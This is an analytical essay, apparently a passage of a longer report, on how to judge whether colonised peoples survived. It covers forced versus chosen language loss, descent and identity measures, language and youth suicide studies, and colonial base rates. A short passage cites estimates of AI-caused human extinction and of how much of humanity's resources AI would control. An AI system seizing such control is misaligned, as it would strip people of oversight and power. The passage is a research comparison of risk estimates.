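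Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had no power to make legal findings, but it concluded in 2015 that the country's policy "can best be described as 'cultural genocide'", which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. Besides the schools, its evidence covered land seizures, bans on ceremonies and restrictions on movement. In 2022 Canada's House of Commons unanimously backed a motion to recognise what happened in the residential schools as genocide, without the qualifier "cultural".

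None of these findings shows whether a people survived. Cultural genocide, like Card's idea of social death, describes what perpetrators did to a group, and an attempt to destroy a people can fail. A finding of cultural genocide is useful in a count of languages because it identifies losses that members of the group did not choose.

### The case for letting speakers choose

Many languages have declined without removals or bans, and some linguists doubt that outsiders should regret it on the speakers' behalf. In 1992 the journal *Language* published a group of essays that urged linguists to help save endangered languages. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who had recorded many small languages himself, praised the essayists' work in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992) but denied that their views suited every country. Tanzania, for example, was trying to unite more than a hundred peoples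 through Swahili and saw tribalism as a threat, so he thought it would be irresponsible for a visiting linguist to do anything that seemed to encourage it.

Ladefoged also based his argument on what speakers themselves wanted. Some younger Toda people in southern India wanted to honour their ancestors but also to be part of modern India, and accepted that this would mean giving up the everyday use of their language. In Kenya he met a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, whose teenage sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this, and was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked what right he himself had to tell the man he was wrong.

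Mufwene adds that linguists tend to count what linguistics loses when a language disappears and seldom ask what its speakers gain by switching to another. If a new language brings work and safety, giving up the old one may be a sensible response to changed circumstances. He writes that "languages do not kill languages" and that speakers give them up, but he blames neither the dominant language nor the speakers, whom he sees as victims of economic changes they did not control.

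Ladefoged's argument about Tanzania is the weaker part of his case because it concerns what a government wants. A state may be wise to promote one language for the sake of unity, but that does not show that speakers of its other languages agreed. Quebec's governments and the founders of Canada's residential schools also had national aims. The example of the Dahalo father is much harder to answer, because he was speaking about his own family and seemed content.

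Nancy Dorian, an American linguist who had spent decades among the last Gaelic speakers of Scotland's east coast, replied to Ladefoged in the same journal in 1993. She denied that linguists could stay neutral by recording a language and leaving its future to others. She argued that where a government favours one language, recording a small one is a political act, and so is declining to support it. She also thought that Ladefoged had looked at too short a period. Parents who drop a stigmatised language are often protecting their children, but once the family is secure, the grandchildren may bitterly regret never learning it.

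Her other objection is that such decisions are ultimately never free. As Tsunoda (2016) reports in *Language Endangerment and Language Revitalization*, Dorian therefore sees no point in the distinction some linguists draw between "language murder", in which outsiders force people to give up a language, and "language suicide", in which the speakers abandon it themselves. She also thinks that talk of suicide blames the victims. Tsunoda agrees. His examples include an old woman in a care home in Halls Creek, Western Australia, where the staff would give her no food, clothes or medicine if she spoke to them in Wanyjirra.

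Dorian is right to object to "suicide", a cruel word for parents trying to feed a family. But it can't be right that no choice of language is ever free, because then a father who smiles about his sons' schooling would be in the same position as a mother whose children the police have taken. Dorian's point about regret also needs care. Grandchildren who regret the loss usually grew up with the advantages their grandparents sought, so their regret shows what the family lost, but it doesn't show that the decision was mistaken.

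Even so, both sides tend to treat learning a dominant language and ceasing to use the old one at home as a single decision, when parents might decide each separately. The woman in Halls Creek had to speak English or Kriol to the nurses, but that did not require her to stop speaking Wanyjirra to her relatives. The Dahalo boys could in principle have learned Swahili and gone to school while keeping Dahalo. Bromham and colleagues cite research that children who study partly in their first language generally do better at school and learn the national language just as well. Their finding about neighbouring languages also suggests that people can keep several languages for generations. If parents believe they have to choose one, it is worth asking who gave them that idea and whether it was true where they lived.

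### A working test for mixed cases

Most language losses fall somewhere between forced and voluntary. Asking what alternatives the parents had and who controlled the schools can help show how far a loss was forced.

Whether the loss of a language was forced depends on what would have happened to a family that learned the dominant language and also kept its own. Knowing that English or Spanish was useful does not settle this. If the family would have lost its children, its safety or its only source of income, the loss was forced. If neighbours would only have laughed at the family, the parents were under pressure but had a real alternative. If good bilingual schools were available and parents still preferred not to use the old language, they chose to give it up.

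The second question matters because parents rarely control what happens in a classroom. It covers who appointed the teachers, which language they used, whether they punished children for speaking another, and whether parents could refuse to send a child. Bromham and colleagues did not find an effect of minority-language laws, which suggests that written law is a poor guide to these conditions. A school can also do harm without attacking the home language. Tsunoda describes how some people in Australia adopted the theory that a language is safest when home and school use different languages. This took Aboriginal languages out of local schools that could have been centres for using them.

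The table applies both questions to five cases.

| Case | What alternatives parents had | Who controlled the schools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian residential schools | Often none, because officials could compel attendance | The government and churches | Forced |
| The Pipil of El Salvador after 1932 | Speaking the language put lives at risk | The state, though schools were not the main cause | Forced |
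| Ireland in the nineteenth century | Families could keep Irish at home, but English was needed for most jobs and for emigration | The government in London, through Irish teachers and clergy | Mixed, with strong pressure |
| Misael's family in Peru | They could stay in the village, with a worse school | Missionaries in the village and outsiders in town | Mixed, with few good options |
| The Dahalo father in Kenya | He could speak Dahalo to his sons, though no school taught it | The Kenyan state | Mostly chosen |

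The Pipil case shows why researchers need to find out why a language was lost before they judge whether the loss was forced. In 1932 the Salvadoran army put down a rural uprising by killing many thousands of people, and soldiers picked out victims who looked or dressed like Indians. Survivors stopped speaking Pipil for fear that it would identify them. No law or teacher had to forbid it, so a researcher who looked only at school records would miss the cause.

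People are most likely to disagree about Ireland. Davis lists Irish among the languages that the English suppressed, while a writer Tsunoda quotes thinks that it "committed suicide". There is good evidence for both views. The state's schools taught in English for most of the nineteenth century, with many parents' support. Those parents sincerely preferred English, but they formed that preference under conditions they would never have chosen. The Famine of the 1840s had killed or driven out a large part of the Irish-speaking population and left emigration as the best hope for many who remained.

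Researchers need to apply the test to the right years, which the speakers' ages can help identify. If the youngest fluent speakers were 70 in 2020, they were born around 1950, and parents largely stopped passing the language on soon after that. A road, mine or school that opened in 1990 cannot be the original cause. Researchers also need to look at the 1920s and 1930s, when those parents were children.

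A mother who spoke only English to her baby in 1955 may have faced no threat from officials and had a bilingual neighbour, so judged by that year alone, she chose to give up her language. But if a teacher had beaten her for speaking it in 1930, and she used only English to protect her daughter from the same treatment, then the school caused the loss, even though it happened 25 years later.

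## Checking the language count against descent, identity and self-government

A researcher can establish that a people lost its language, and even that officials forced the loss, without knowing whether the people survived. The answer may differ depending on whether the researcher judges survival by descent, self-government or self-identification, as it does for the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Taíno of the Caribbean and the Nahua of central Mexico.

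### Aboriginal Tasmanians

Truganini, a Nuenonne woman from Bruny Island, died in Hobart on 8 May 1876, and for about a century afterwards many books described her as the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Between 3,000 and 10,000 Aboriginal people had lived in Tasmania when British colonists arrived in 1803. War and disease killed most of them within thirty years. The colonial government then exiled the survivors to Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where most of them died.

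Even so, Aboriginal Tasmanians never became extinct. Colonists declared them extinct by counting only people with no European ancestors, the strictest possible test of descent. Even by that standard, they seem to have missed a Tasmanian woman called Suke, who probably lived on Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, until the 1880s. They also disregarded the children of Aboriginal women and European sealers on the Bass Strait islands. In 1912 the state created a reserve for this community on Cape Barren Island, but officials called its members "half-castes" and still treated Aboriginal Tasmanians as extinct.

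Estimates of the number of Aboriginal Tasmanians today run from about 6,000 to 23,572, the number of people in Tasmania who identified as Indigenous in the 2016 census. The census figure includes people whose families came from the mainland, but much of the gap comes from disagreement over who counts as Aboriginal. In a 1983 case about a Tasmanian dam, a High Court judge defined an Aboriginal person as someone who is of Aboriginal descent, identifies as Aboriginal and is accepted by the Aboriginal community. Australian governments have used similar tests since. The Lia Pootah claim descent from Aboriginal women who stayed on the main island, but the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a long-established community organisation, has not accepted them. In 2016 the state government stopped requiring documents to prove ancestry, over the Centre's objections.

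The language measure gives a much bleaker result. Europeans recorded fragments of between 8 and 16 Tasmanian languages, and nobody has used any of them for daily conversation since the 1830s. The last speaker, Fanny Cochrane Smith, died in 1905. In 1972 her granddaughters could give two linguists five words, one sentence and a short song. In 1992 the Centre began building palawa kani from the remains of several of the old languages, because too little of any one had survived. It had between 251 and 500 users in 2018. Counting palawa kani as a surviving language would give Tasmania a survival rate of 6 to 13 per cent, but it is a different language from any that people spoke in 1803.

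Some customs continued throughout. Women on the Bass Strait islands still thread shell necklaces, as their ancestors did before colonisation, and families still gather there to harvest young seabirds. Self-government ended, and although an elected Aboriginal land council has owned some sites since 1995, it holds them under a state law that parliament could repeal.

### The Taíno

Columbus met the Taíno in the Bahamas and the larger Caribbean islands in 1492. Forced labour, war and epidemics destroyed their chiefdoms within a few decades. Their language went out of use, apart from words that passed into Spanish and English, such as "canoe", "hammock" and "hurricane". Historians long described the Taíno as extinct, and geneticists can now check whether they left descendants.

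*Origins and genetic legacies of the Caribbean Taino* (Schroeder et al., 2018) reports the genome of a woman who lived in the Bahamas about 1,000 years ago. Her closest living relatives outside the islands were speakers of Arawakan languages in northern South America. The Indigenous parts of some modern Caribbean genomes are also closely related to hers, so at least some of this ancestry came from the islands' own people and not from mainlanders who arrived later.

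*A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study published online in December 2020 and in print in 2021, analysed the DNA of 174 ancient people from the Bahamas, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico, Curaçao and Venezuela, together with 89 from earlier work. The New York Times (2020) reported that Taíno ancestry averages about 14 per cent in Puerto Rico, 6 per cent in the Dominican Republic and 4 per cent in Cuba. These figures are average shares of each person's ancestry, not the proportion of islanders who are Taíno. A typical Puerto Rican has a modest amount of Taíno ancestry along with a good deal of European and African ancestry.

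Measuring a people's survival by descent can suggest that they flourished when they did not. About 14 per cent of the ancestry of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people is Taíno, which is equivalent to about 460,000 people of wholly Taíno descent. Fernandes and colleagues estimated that Puerto Rico and Hispaniola together had only tens of thousands of inhabitants before contact, though other scholars have put the number far higher. If the low estimate is right, Puerto Rico today has several times as much Taíno ancestry as both islands had in 1492, even though the Taíno did not flourish under Spanish rule.

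Estimates of the genetic legacy also depend on which DNA researchers examine. *Genetic origin, admixture, and asymmetry in maternal and paternal human lineages*, a study of Cubans, found that about a third of lineages passed from mother to child were Native American, compared with less than 5 per cent of ancestry in earlier work on the rest of the genome. It found no Native American lineages among those passed from father to son. This is probably because European men had children with Indigenous women while few Indigenous men left sons.

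Some of this ancestry may not be Taíno. *Exploring Cuba's population structure and demographic history using genome-wide data*, which used DNA from 860 people, put Native American ancestry at 10 per cent in the eastern provinces and 5 per cent elsewhere. The closest matches included peoples of Mexico and Central America, some of whom moved to Cuba in colonial times. The case for local continuity is stronger in Puerto Rico, where particular maternal lineages from before contact still occur among islanders, according to *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*.

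Far fewer people identify as Taíno than have Taíno ancestors. In the 2010 US census, about 9,400 people in Puerto Rico, or roughly one in 400, reported being Taíno. Since the 1970s, Puerto Ricans on the island and in New York and New Jersey have founded Taíno organisations, held ceremonies and tried to rebuild the language from surviving words and related Arawakan languages. They maintain that families in the mountains quietly kept up Taíno farming, healing and beliefs, and that officials left the Taíno out of the records.

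The historian Gabriel Haslip-Viera, who edited a book of essays on the revival, regards it as a modern invention and thinks it plays down the island's African heritage. The genetic studies refute the claim that the Taíno left no descendants, but they do not settle this dispute, because a Puerto Rican who identifies as Taíno may have no more Taíno ancestry than a neighbour who does not. Evidence that particular families passed on a Taíno identity through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries would help the revivalists most. There is some for eastern Cuba, where a few mountain communities have long called themselves Indian, though they speak Spanish.

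### The Nahua after 1521

The Nahua are the people of central Mexico who speak Nahuatl. The best-known of them, the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, led the alliance now called the Aztec Empire, which fell to Hernán Cortés and his allies in 1521. Most of those allies were Indigenous, and many were Nahua from Tlaxcala, a state the empire had never conquered. The empire's fall is therefore a poor measure of self-government for the Nahua as a whole, because the Tlaxcalans were on the winning side.

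James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) measures self-government at the level of the town. He worked mainly from documents that Nahua people wrote in their own language with the Roman alphabet, such as wills, land sales, petitions and council minutes. He found that the basic unit of Nahua life was the *altepetl*, a small state with its own ruler, land and temple. The Spaniards depended on these states to collect tribute and organise labour, so they turned each one into a parish and a municipality with an elected council. Local nobles filled the council seats and ran the town much as before. Lockhart thought the arrangement worked partly because of a "double mistaken identity", in which each side took the other's institutions for a version of its own.

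He also traced what happened to the language, in three stages.

1. Until about 1550, Nahuatl hardly changed. Speakers described new things in their own words and called a horse a "deer", for example.
2. From about 1550 to 1650, they borrowed a great many Spanish nouns but left the grammar mostly alone.
3. After about 1650, they also borrowed verbs, prepositions and idioms, as more of them became bilingual.

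Lockhart linked each stage to how often ordinary Nahua people dealt with Spaniards, and found that Nahua forms of government and labour changed at roughly the same times. This supports using language as evidence about a whole way of life. However, the evidence is in the borrowed words and altered grammar. A count of speakers would not have revealed any of the three stages, since nearly every Nahua child was still learning Nahuatl in 1700.

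In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall, a former student of Lockhart's, includes among the myths the belief that the conquest was complete within a few years. He traces this belief to the conquerors, who had to report success to the king to earn offices and pensions. But an independent Maya kingdom held out in what is now Guatemala until 1697, and Spanish rule over many other regions was thin or indirect. Another of the seven myths is that Indigenous societies simply collapsed after the conquest.

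Lockhart's sources may make the aftermath of the conquest look gentler than it was. Only towns that still had a council left council minutes, and epidemics and forced resettlement emptied many places. By most estimates, central Mexico's population fell by 80 per cent or more over the following century. Still, Lockhart's evidence shows that surviving towns governed themselves in Nahuatl for a long time under a foreign king.

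Much of the later damage came after Spanish rule ended. Independent Mexico abolished the separate legal status of Indian towns in the 1820s, and an 1856 law broke up much of the land they held in common. The 2020 census counted about 1.65 million Nahuatl speakers, few of whom live in the valley where Tenochtitlan stood. Researchers who stopped at 1700 would have concluded that the Nahua had survived by nearly every measure, and starting at 1850 might have led them to blame the wrong government for the damage.

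### The four verdicts side by side

The table applies the four measures to these peoples and to some from earlier cases.

| People | Descent | Self-government | Language and custom | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians today | Yes | No, though a council owns some land | Languages lost, some customs kept | Yes, with disputes over who belongs |
| Taíno today | Yes, as a small part of many people's ancestry | No | Language lost, continuity of customs disputed | Yes, for a small revival movement |
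| Nahua in 1700 | Yes | Yes, in towns under Spanish rule | Yes | Yes, but mainly as members of a town |
| Nahua today | Yes | Limited | Yes, though many communities are shifting to Spanish | Yes |
| Xhosa today | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irish today | Yes | Yes | Language mostly lost, many customs kept | Yes |
| Yurok today | Yes | Partly, through a tribal government | No known first-language speakers, but learners and some customs | Yes |

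Every row of the table has a "yes" for both descent and self-identification, partly because the table, like the Latin American atlas, leaves out peoples that no longer exist as a group. These two measures therefore cannot show that one of these peoples fared worse than another.

Language and self-government each distinguish between the cases, but the two measures often give different results. The Xhosa and the Irish have opposite results on both measures. A researcher who knew only that a people had kept its language could not safely guess whether it still governed itself.

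According to the entry on Nahua identity in 1700, people thought of themselves as belonging to places such as Tlaxcala or Xochimilco, and seldom used any name for all Nahuatl speakers. This is another difficulty for the language count, which shows one people that survived, whereas by self-identification central Mexico had hundreds of small peoples, some of which disappeared.

### How the other measures mislead

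The weakness of self-identification is clearest in the US census. The number of American Indians and Alaska Natives rose by 87 per cent between 2010 and 2020, and most of the increase came from people who also gave another race. That group grew by about 160 per cent, from 2.3 to 5.9 million, while the number who gave no other race grew by 27 per cent.

In 2020 the Census Bureau began inviting people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins, and it read up to 200 characters of each answer, compared with 30 in 2010. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "German, Irish and Cherokee" was therefore more likely to be counted in the Indigenous total. The form also gave "Aztec" and "Mayan" as examples of Indigenous groups. About 387,000 people gave Aztec as their only race and tribe, more than the 315,000 who gave only Navajo Nation. Most of the Aztec respondents probably speak English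 or Spanish and no Nahuatl.

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. The sociologist Carolyn Liebler and two colleagues linked individuals' responses in the 2000 and 2010 censuses and found that large numbers had joined the American Indian category and similarly large numbers had left it, so most of this movement did not show in the totals. None of this shows that the new answers were insincere, but a people's census count can nearly double without any change in how its members live, so a rising count is poor evidence of recovery.

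Counting only people a community accepts as members removes some of this uncertainty. In 2020 about 1.5 million people in the United States reported being Cherokee, but the three federally recognised Cherokee tribes had around 400,000 members. However, a tribe's enrolment rules may exclude people whom many members regard as relatives.

DNA cannot provide the missing test of membership. Fernandes and colleagues warn that genetic ancestry "should not be conflated with perceptions of identity". When the US senator Elizabeth Warren published a DNA analysis in 2018 to support a family story of Cherokee ancestry, the Cherokee Nation replied that such tests are useless for deciding who is a citizen. Under an 1866 treaty, its citizens include descendants of Black people whom Cherokees had enslaved. Some of these descendants have no Cherokee ancestors. A genetic count would exclude them and include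 people whose only tie to the nation is a distant Cherokee ancestor.

Governments can grant and withdraw legal recognition, so it is a less objective measure than it looks. The US Congress ended federal recognition of the Menominee of Wisconsin in 1961 and restored it in 1973. In between, the Menominee lost their hospital and much of their income, but they remained a people. In 1897 a government lawyer decided that the Miami who had stayed in Indiana were no longer a tribe, though their relatives in Oklahoma, who now share in the revival of the Myaamia language, still were. In Puerto Rico, a Spanish census of 1787 listed about 2,300 Indians, and soon after 1800 officials stopped using the category. A historian who relied on those records could mistake that change for the end of the Taíno.

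Language use is harder to fake and slower to change than measures of descent, identity or self-government, and no government can create speakers by redesigning a form. But language use can still be a poor guide to who has survived, as Guaraní in Paraguay shows.

### Whether language matters to a people's members

Counting languages makes sense as a way to judge a people's fate only if its members care whether their language survives, and many clearly do, as Marmion and colleagues found in Australia. In interviews in Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory in Canada's Arctic, one woman said of losing her fluency, "I'm supposed to be Inuk and I can't speak my language fully." But people can value a language without being harmed by its loss, so researchers have also looked for links between language and health.

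The most famous evidence comes from First Nations communities, or bands, in British Columbia. *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations* describes how the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde first asked individual adolescents why they were still the same person despite having changed. More than 200 ordinary young people could give some reason. Among actively suicidal patients in a psychiatric hospital, 85 per cent could not, but the group had only about 13 members, all but two of whom failed to give a reason. Chandler and Lalonde suspected that a community that lost its connection with its past and future might put its young people at similar risk.

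Their first test of this idea, *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), compared youth suicide across the province's nearly 200 bands between 1987 and 1992. It measured cultural continuity by six signs: self-government, land claims, and local control or provision of education, health services, cultural facilities, and police and fire services. Bands with all six had no youth suicides in those years, while bands with none had rates more than ten times the national average.

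In 2007 Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde added language to the list in *Aboriginal language knowledge and youth suicide*. They used the 1996 census to divide 152 bands into those where more than half the members could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language and those where fewer could. Loggie's 2025 master's thesis, *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit*, reports the results.

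| | Bands | Youth suicides, 1987–1992 | Yearly rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half know the language | 16 | 1 | 13.00 |
| Half or fewer know it | 136 | 84 | 96.59 |

The rate in the first group was less than a seventh of the rate in the second. *What is language for us?*, an article on planning for the Anishinaabe language, quotes the study's summary that youth suicide rates "effectively dropped to zero" in the bands with high language knowledge.

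That summary rests on a single suicide in six years. At a rate of 13 per 100,000, this implies that the 16 bands had only about 1,300 young people between them. At the other bands' rate, seven or eight of them would have died by suicide. If suicides were independent events, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 studies. But one more death would have doubled the 16 bands' rate.

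Suicides are not independent either, because one death in a small community can lead to others. Chandler and Lalonde report that more than 90 per cent of the youth suicides occurred in less than 10 per cent of the bands. If 15 of the 152 bands accounted for almost all the deaths, 16 bands chosen at random would include none of those 15 about one time in six. On that assumption, the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

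It is also unclear whether language caused the lower rates. Bands that had kept their language may have differed in many other ways, such as how remote they were or how long their children had attended residential schools. Hallett and colleagues compared bands with the same number of the six other signs, and rates were still lower where more people knew the language. But the 16 bands had only one death among them, so nearly all of those comparisons were between a rate of zero in a handful of small communities and a higher rate elsewhere. The census also measured language several years after the deaths.

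Oster and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, point out that the six original signs may partly measure local self-government rather than culture. Hallett himself had earlier suggested calling them "local control", and running a fire service does not obviously preserve a tradition. If the signs do measure self-government, the 1998 study is better evidence that self-government matters to people's lives than that custom matters. Oster and colleagues used the actual share of people who knew the language in each of 31 Alberta communities instead of the 50 per cent cut-off. Diabetes was less common where the share was higher, even after they allowed for social and economic differences.

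Attempts to find the same link with suicide elsewhere have had mixed results. Gibson, Stuart and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people*, studied 127 deaths among people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland between 2001 and 2015. The rate was 24 per 100,000 in areas where more people spoke an Indigenous language at home and 20 in the other areas, a difference that could be due to chance. But rates were 80 per cent higher in areas where people took less part in cultural and community life, and 2.7 times as high in areas where more people reported discrimination.

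This is a weak test of the Canadian finding, because an area counted as having high language use if as few as 5 per cent of its Indigenous residents spoke an Indigenous language at home. Only two areas in Queensland passed 50 per cent. A second analysis, of people aged 15 to 24, also showed no clear link overall. However, Griffith News' *Indigenous languages and cultural connection may help lower First Nations young peoples* (2021) reported that suicide rates were lower where language use was higher, by 26 per cent in remote areas and 34 per cent in areas with the most discrimination. Researchers who divide their data in several ways are more likely to find some link by chance, so these two results need repeating.

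Loggie's own study compared changes over time in 25 Nunavut communities, which is better than comparing different places at one date. He tested five measures of Inuktut, the Inuit language, against changes in suicide rates between 1999–2006 and 2007–2014. Only the share of people speaking mainly Inuktut at home showed a clear link. Each extra percentage point of growth in that share went with a further drop of about four suicides per 100,000 people a year, and income, education and unemployment did not explain this. Knowledge of the language, the measure used in British Columbia, showed no clear link.

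This fits the view that what matters is whether parents use the language with their children. But in a community of 1,000 people, one suicide over eight years changes the yearly rate by 12.5 per 100,000, so the figures are very unstable. Across Nunavut, the average share of people speaking mainly Inuktut at home fell from 71 to 64 per cent between 2001 and 2016, and the average suicide rate also fell.

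Greenland is a stronger warning that a people can easily pass the language measure while its young people are in severe distress. Nearly all Inuit there speak Greenlandic, an official language, yet Loggie cites research that found suicide rates of 400 to 500 per 100,000 among young men. Surveys in Greenland found no significant link between people's command of the language and suicidal thoughts.

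Reviews of the wider research are more favourable. Whalen, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization*, examined 130 publications and found that 62.1 per cent of the reported effects on health, education and well-being were positive, 16.6 per cent neutral and 21.4 per cent negative. They acknowledge that studies based on self-reports tend to lean positive. Without those studies, the positive share is about 55 per cent. UBC News' *How language revitalization boosts Indigenous health* (2025) describes a newer review in which about 78 per cent of studies were positive, but that review included both community and academic sources. Counting studies in this way gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one.

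A survey of 350 people in the Guatemalan town of Panajachel suggests one way language could affect well-being. People there generally regard someone as Maya only if they speak a Mayan language. Respondents who did not speak their parents' Mayan language were especially likely to have suicidal thoughts, and some felt they belonged with neither Maya nor non-Maya people. Where people must speak a language to be accepted, those who lose it can also lose their place in the community. In Ireland, where nobody has to speak Irish to be accepted as Irish, losing the language need not have that effect.

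## Turning the counts into a base rate

A base rate is the share of past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 30 of a doctor's last 100 patients with a disease recovered, the doctor can start with a 30 per cent chance of recovery for the next patient, then adjust for age and general health. The colonial record can supply a starting estimate of a people's chance of survival. It covers only peoples that a stronger society overran, so anyone estimating the overall risk must also estimate the chance of being overrun.

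### One record, several probabilities

The simplest estimate divides the number of survivals (k) by the number of cases (n). With few cases this can give far too extreme a result, since three losses out of three would put the chance of survival at zero. A common correction is (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1), which gives 12.5 per cent for the same three losses. Zach Freitas-Groff uses it in *AGI catastrophe and takeover* to estimate starting probabilities for disasters from superhuman AI, because no invention has yet caused human extinction and the simple estimate would be zero. The correction hardly matters with hundreds of cases. Australia's 12 strong traditional languages out of 250 come to about 5 per cent with or without it.

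| What has to last | Australia | United States and Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living descendants | Nearly all large groups | Nearly all large groups | Nearly all large groups |
| A language that people still use | 48% | 62% | 12–16% |
| A language that children still learn | 5% | 13% | About 10% |
| An independent state | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The entries for descendants are a judgement, because nobody has made a count. Even the Taíno and the Aboriginal Tasmanians left descendants, so most other large groups probably did too. A small band that died in an epidemic may have left neither descendants nor records. Brazil's figure for languages that children learn is also rough. It is based on the assumption that Brazil matches South America as a whole, where Krauss estimated in 1992 that children were still learning nearly three-quarters of the living languages.

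Within Australia and the Americas, the choice of measure affects the base rate much more than the choice of country. The share of languages in use differs by up to 50 percentage points between countries, and the other rates differ by much less. In every country, the rate ranges from nearly 100 per cent to zero depending on the measure. The choice of country would matter more if the table included Africa, where most colonies regained independence and far fewer languages were lost.

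Other base rates also depend on definitions. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay on LessWrong, counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Raising the threshold to 10 per cent cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent a year. Freitas-Groff's comparisons, which include new species, governments and earlier inventions but not colonial contact, give average probabilities of 0.03 to 4 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2070. They give far higher average estimates, 16 to 26 per cent, for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control.

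### Counting by language, by people or by person

Suppose a region has ten languages. Twenty peoples, with 91,000 members between them, speak the largest. Each of the other nine belongs to a single people of 1,000. After colonisation, only the largest language is still in use. The survival rate is 10 per cent by language (1 of 10), 69 per cent by people (20 of 29) and 91 per cent by person (91,000 of 100,000).

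The real record probably leans the same way, since Quechua and Nahuatl had many speakers at contact and still do, while many small languages around them vanished. Few regions have good enough figures for speakers at contact to work this out properly.

Weighting by person can also hide an enormous number of deaths. In the invented region, the 91,000 speakers could have fallen to 9,000 without changing the 91 per cent. According to Torre, the research that raised the estimate of Australia's population in 1788 also found that the population fell by 93 per cent after colonisation. That figure is more useful than any count of languages to someone asking what an encounter would do to the people alive at the time.

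How to weight the cases depends on the question. Counting by language suits a question about human diversity. For the fate of a very large society, the Nahua and the Andean Quechua speakers are better guides than the speakers of an average Australian language, who were far fewer. But there are only a few such large peoples, so an estimate based on them is less certain.

### Hundreds of languages and one colonial power

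Twelve successes among Australia's 250 languages would put the underlying rate between about 3 and 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if the languages were independent trials. They were not, because they all met settlers from the same empire, who brought the same diseases and later ran similar schools.

Survey statisticians handle this problem by calculating an effective number of cases:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

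Here r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two languages, from 0 if they were unrelated to 1 if they were always the same. Nobody has measured r for Australia. If it were only 0.1, the 250 languages would count as about 10 independent cases, and the range would widen to between less than 1 per cent and about 35 per cent. Discovering more languages would not help, because at that correlation even a million would provide no more information than 10 independent cases, and only other colonial encounters could add much.

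Those encounters are not fully independent either. Australia, Canada and the United States all began as British colonies and all removed Indigenous children from their families. But outcomes differed a good deal within each country. In Canada, for example, Atikamekw grew while Haida declined. The table above probably contains more than three independent cases, but far fewer than the hundreds of languages it covers. This dependence makes the 5 per cent figure a much less reliable guide to the next case, though it does not make the figure wrong.

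### Cases that have not finished

A language with six elderly speakers counts as surviving today but probably will not in thirty years. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still ill. They record those patients as alive so far rather than cured.

Bromham and colleagues estimated how many languages are in this position. They took each language's number of first-language speakers, used its grade to judge which generations speak it, and applied death rates to estimate when the last speaker would probably die. They call the result an "extinction debt", a term from biology for species that still exist but can no longer sustain themselves. Without new efforts to pass languages on, they expect the rate of loss to triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and at least 1,500 languages to lose their last speakers by 2100. A third of those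 languages have little or no documentation. The researchers assume that every language now stable will remain so, which makes their forecast cautious in one way.

About 6,200 of the languages in their data still had first-language speakers, so losing 1,500 would remove roughly a quarter. If Australia lost the same proportion of the 121 traditional languages in use there in 2018–19, about 92 would remain, and the survival rate would fall from 48 to 37 per cent. That is probably still too high, because children are learning far fewer languages in Australia than in most of the world. If only the 12 strong languages lasted, the rate would be 5 per cent.

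Revival could improve these figures. Closing the Gap, the Australian government's site for its Indigenous policy targets, reports that between 31 and 40 of the languages in the same survey were gaining speakers. Bromham and colleagues counted such gains in their forecast only if revival produced children who speak the language as their first language.

The year 2100 is also an arbitrary place to stop. Several Canadian languages will probably still have a few elderly speakers then, and so would count as survivors. A range is better, with the number of languages now in use as the upper limit and the number that children are learning as the lower one.

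### Losses that would have happened anyway

Languages also disappear without European colonists, so a survival rate of 48 per cent does not mean that colonisation caused the loss of the other 52 per cent. Until recently it was hard to say how common such losses were. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* repeats an older estimate that there were 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming, which would mean that diversity had been falling for most of the past 12,000 years.

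A July 2026 study in *Science* by Damián Blasi, Marcus Hamilton, Russell Gray and Claire Bowern reached a different conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes their method.

1. They took the sizes of 171 hunter-gatherer and fishing societies as a guide to the size of language groups before farming.
2. They divided the estimated world population of 12,000 years ago, 4.4 to 7 million, into groups of that size. This gave about 4,500 to 6,200 languages, with a wider plausible range of 3,300 to 7,800.
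3. They modelled thousands of possible paths from that starting point to today's roughly 7,500 spoken and signed languages. The world's population grew along independently estimated lines, and the average number of people per language was allowed to rise.

In the models, the number of languages usually peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell steeply. Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* puts the peak at 20,000 to 75,000 languages. In Science Friday's *Researchers identify a ‘golden age’ of language diversity* (2026), Blasi says the range is so wide because the assumptions are general. Farming fed more people, so more languages could form, but it also allowed larger societies in which more people shared one language. Blasi suspects that early Iron Age empires then destroyed many languages by killing their speakers, absorbing them or pushing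 them onto poorer land. The model's results don't show which empires were responsible, or whether empires were the cause.

The starting number of languages may be too high, because early languages may have had more speakers than the model assumes. Blasi puts the typical size of a hunter-gatherer group at 800 to 1,000 people, whereas the newer population estimate for Australia implies about 8,900 speakers per language in 1788. Epidemics may also have shrunk some of the 171 societies before anyone counted them. The finding that losses began before 1500 seems more reliable than any of the totals, since Latin and Chinese had replaced many languages by then.

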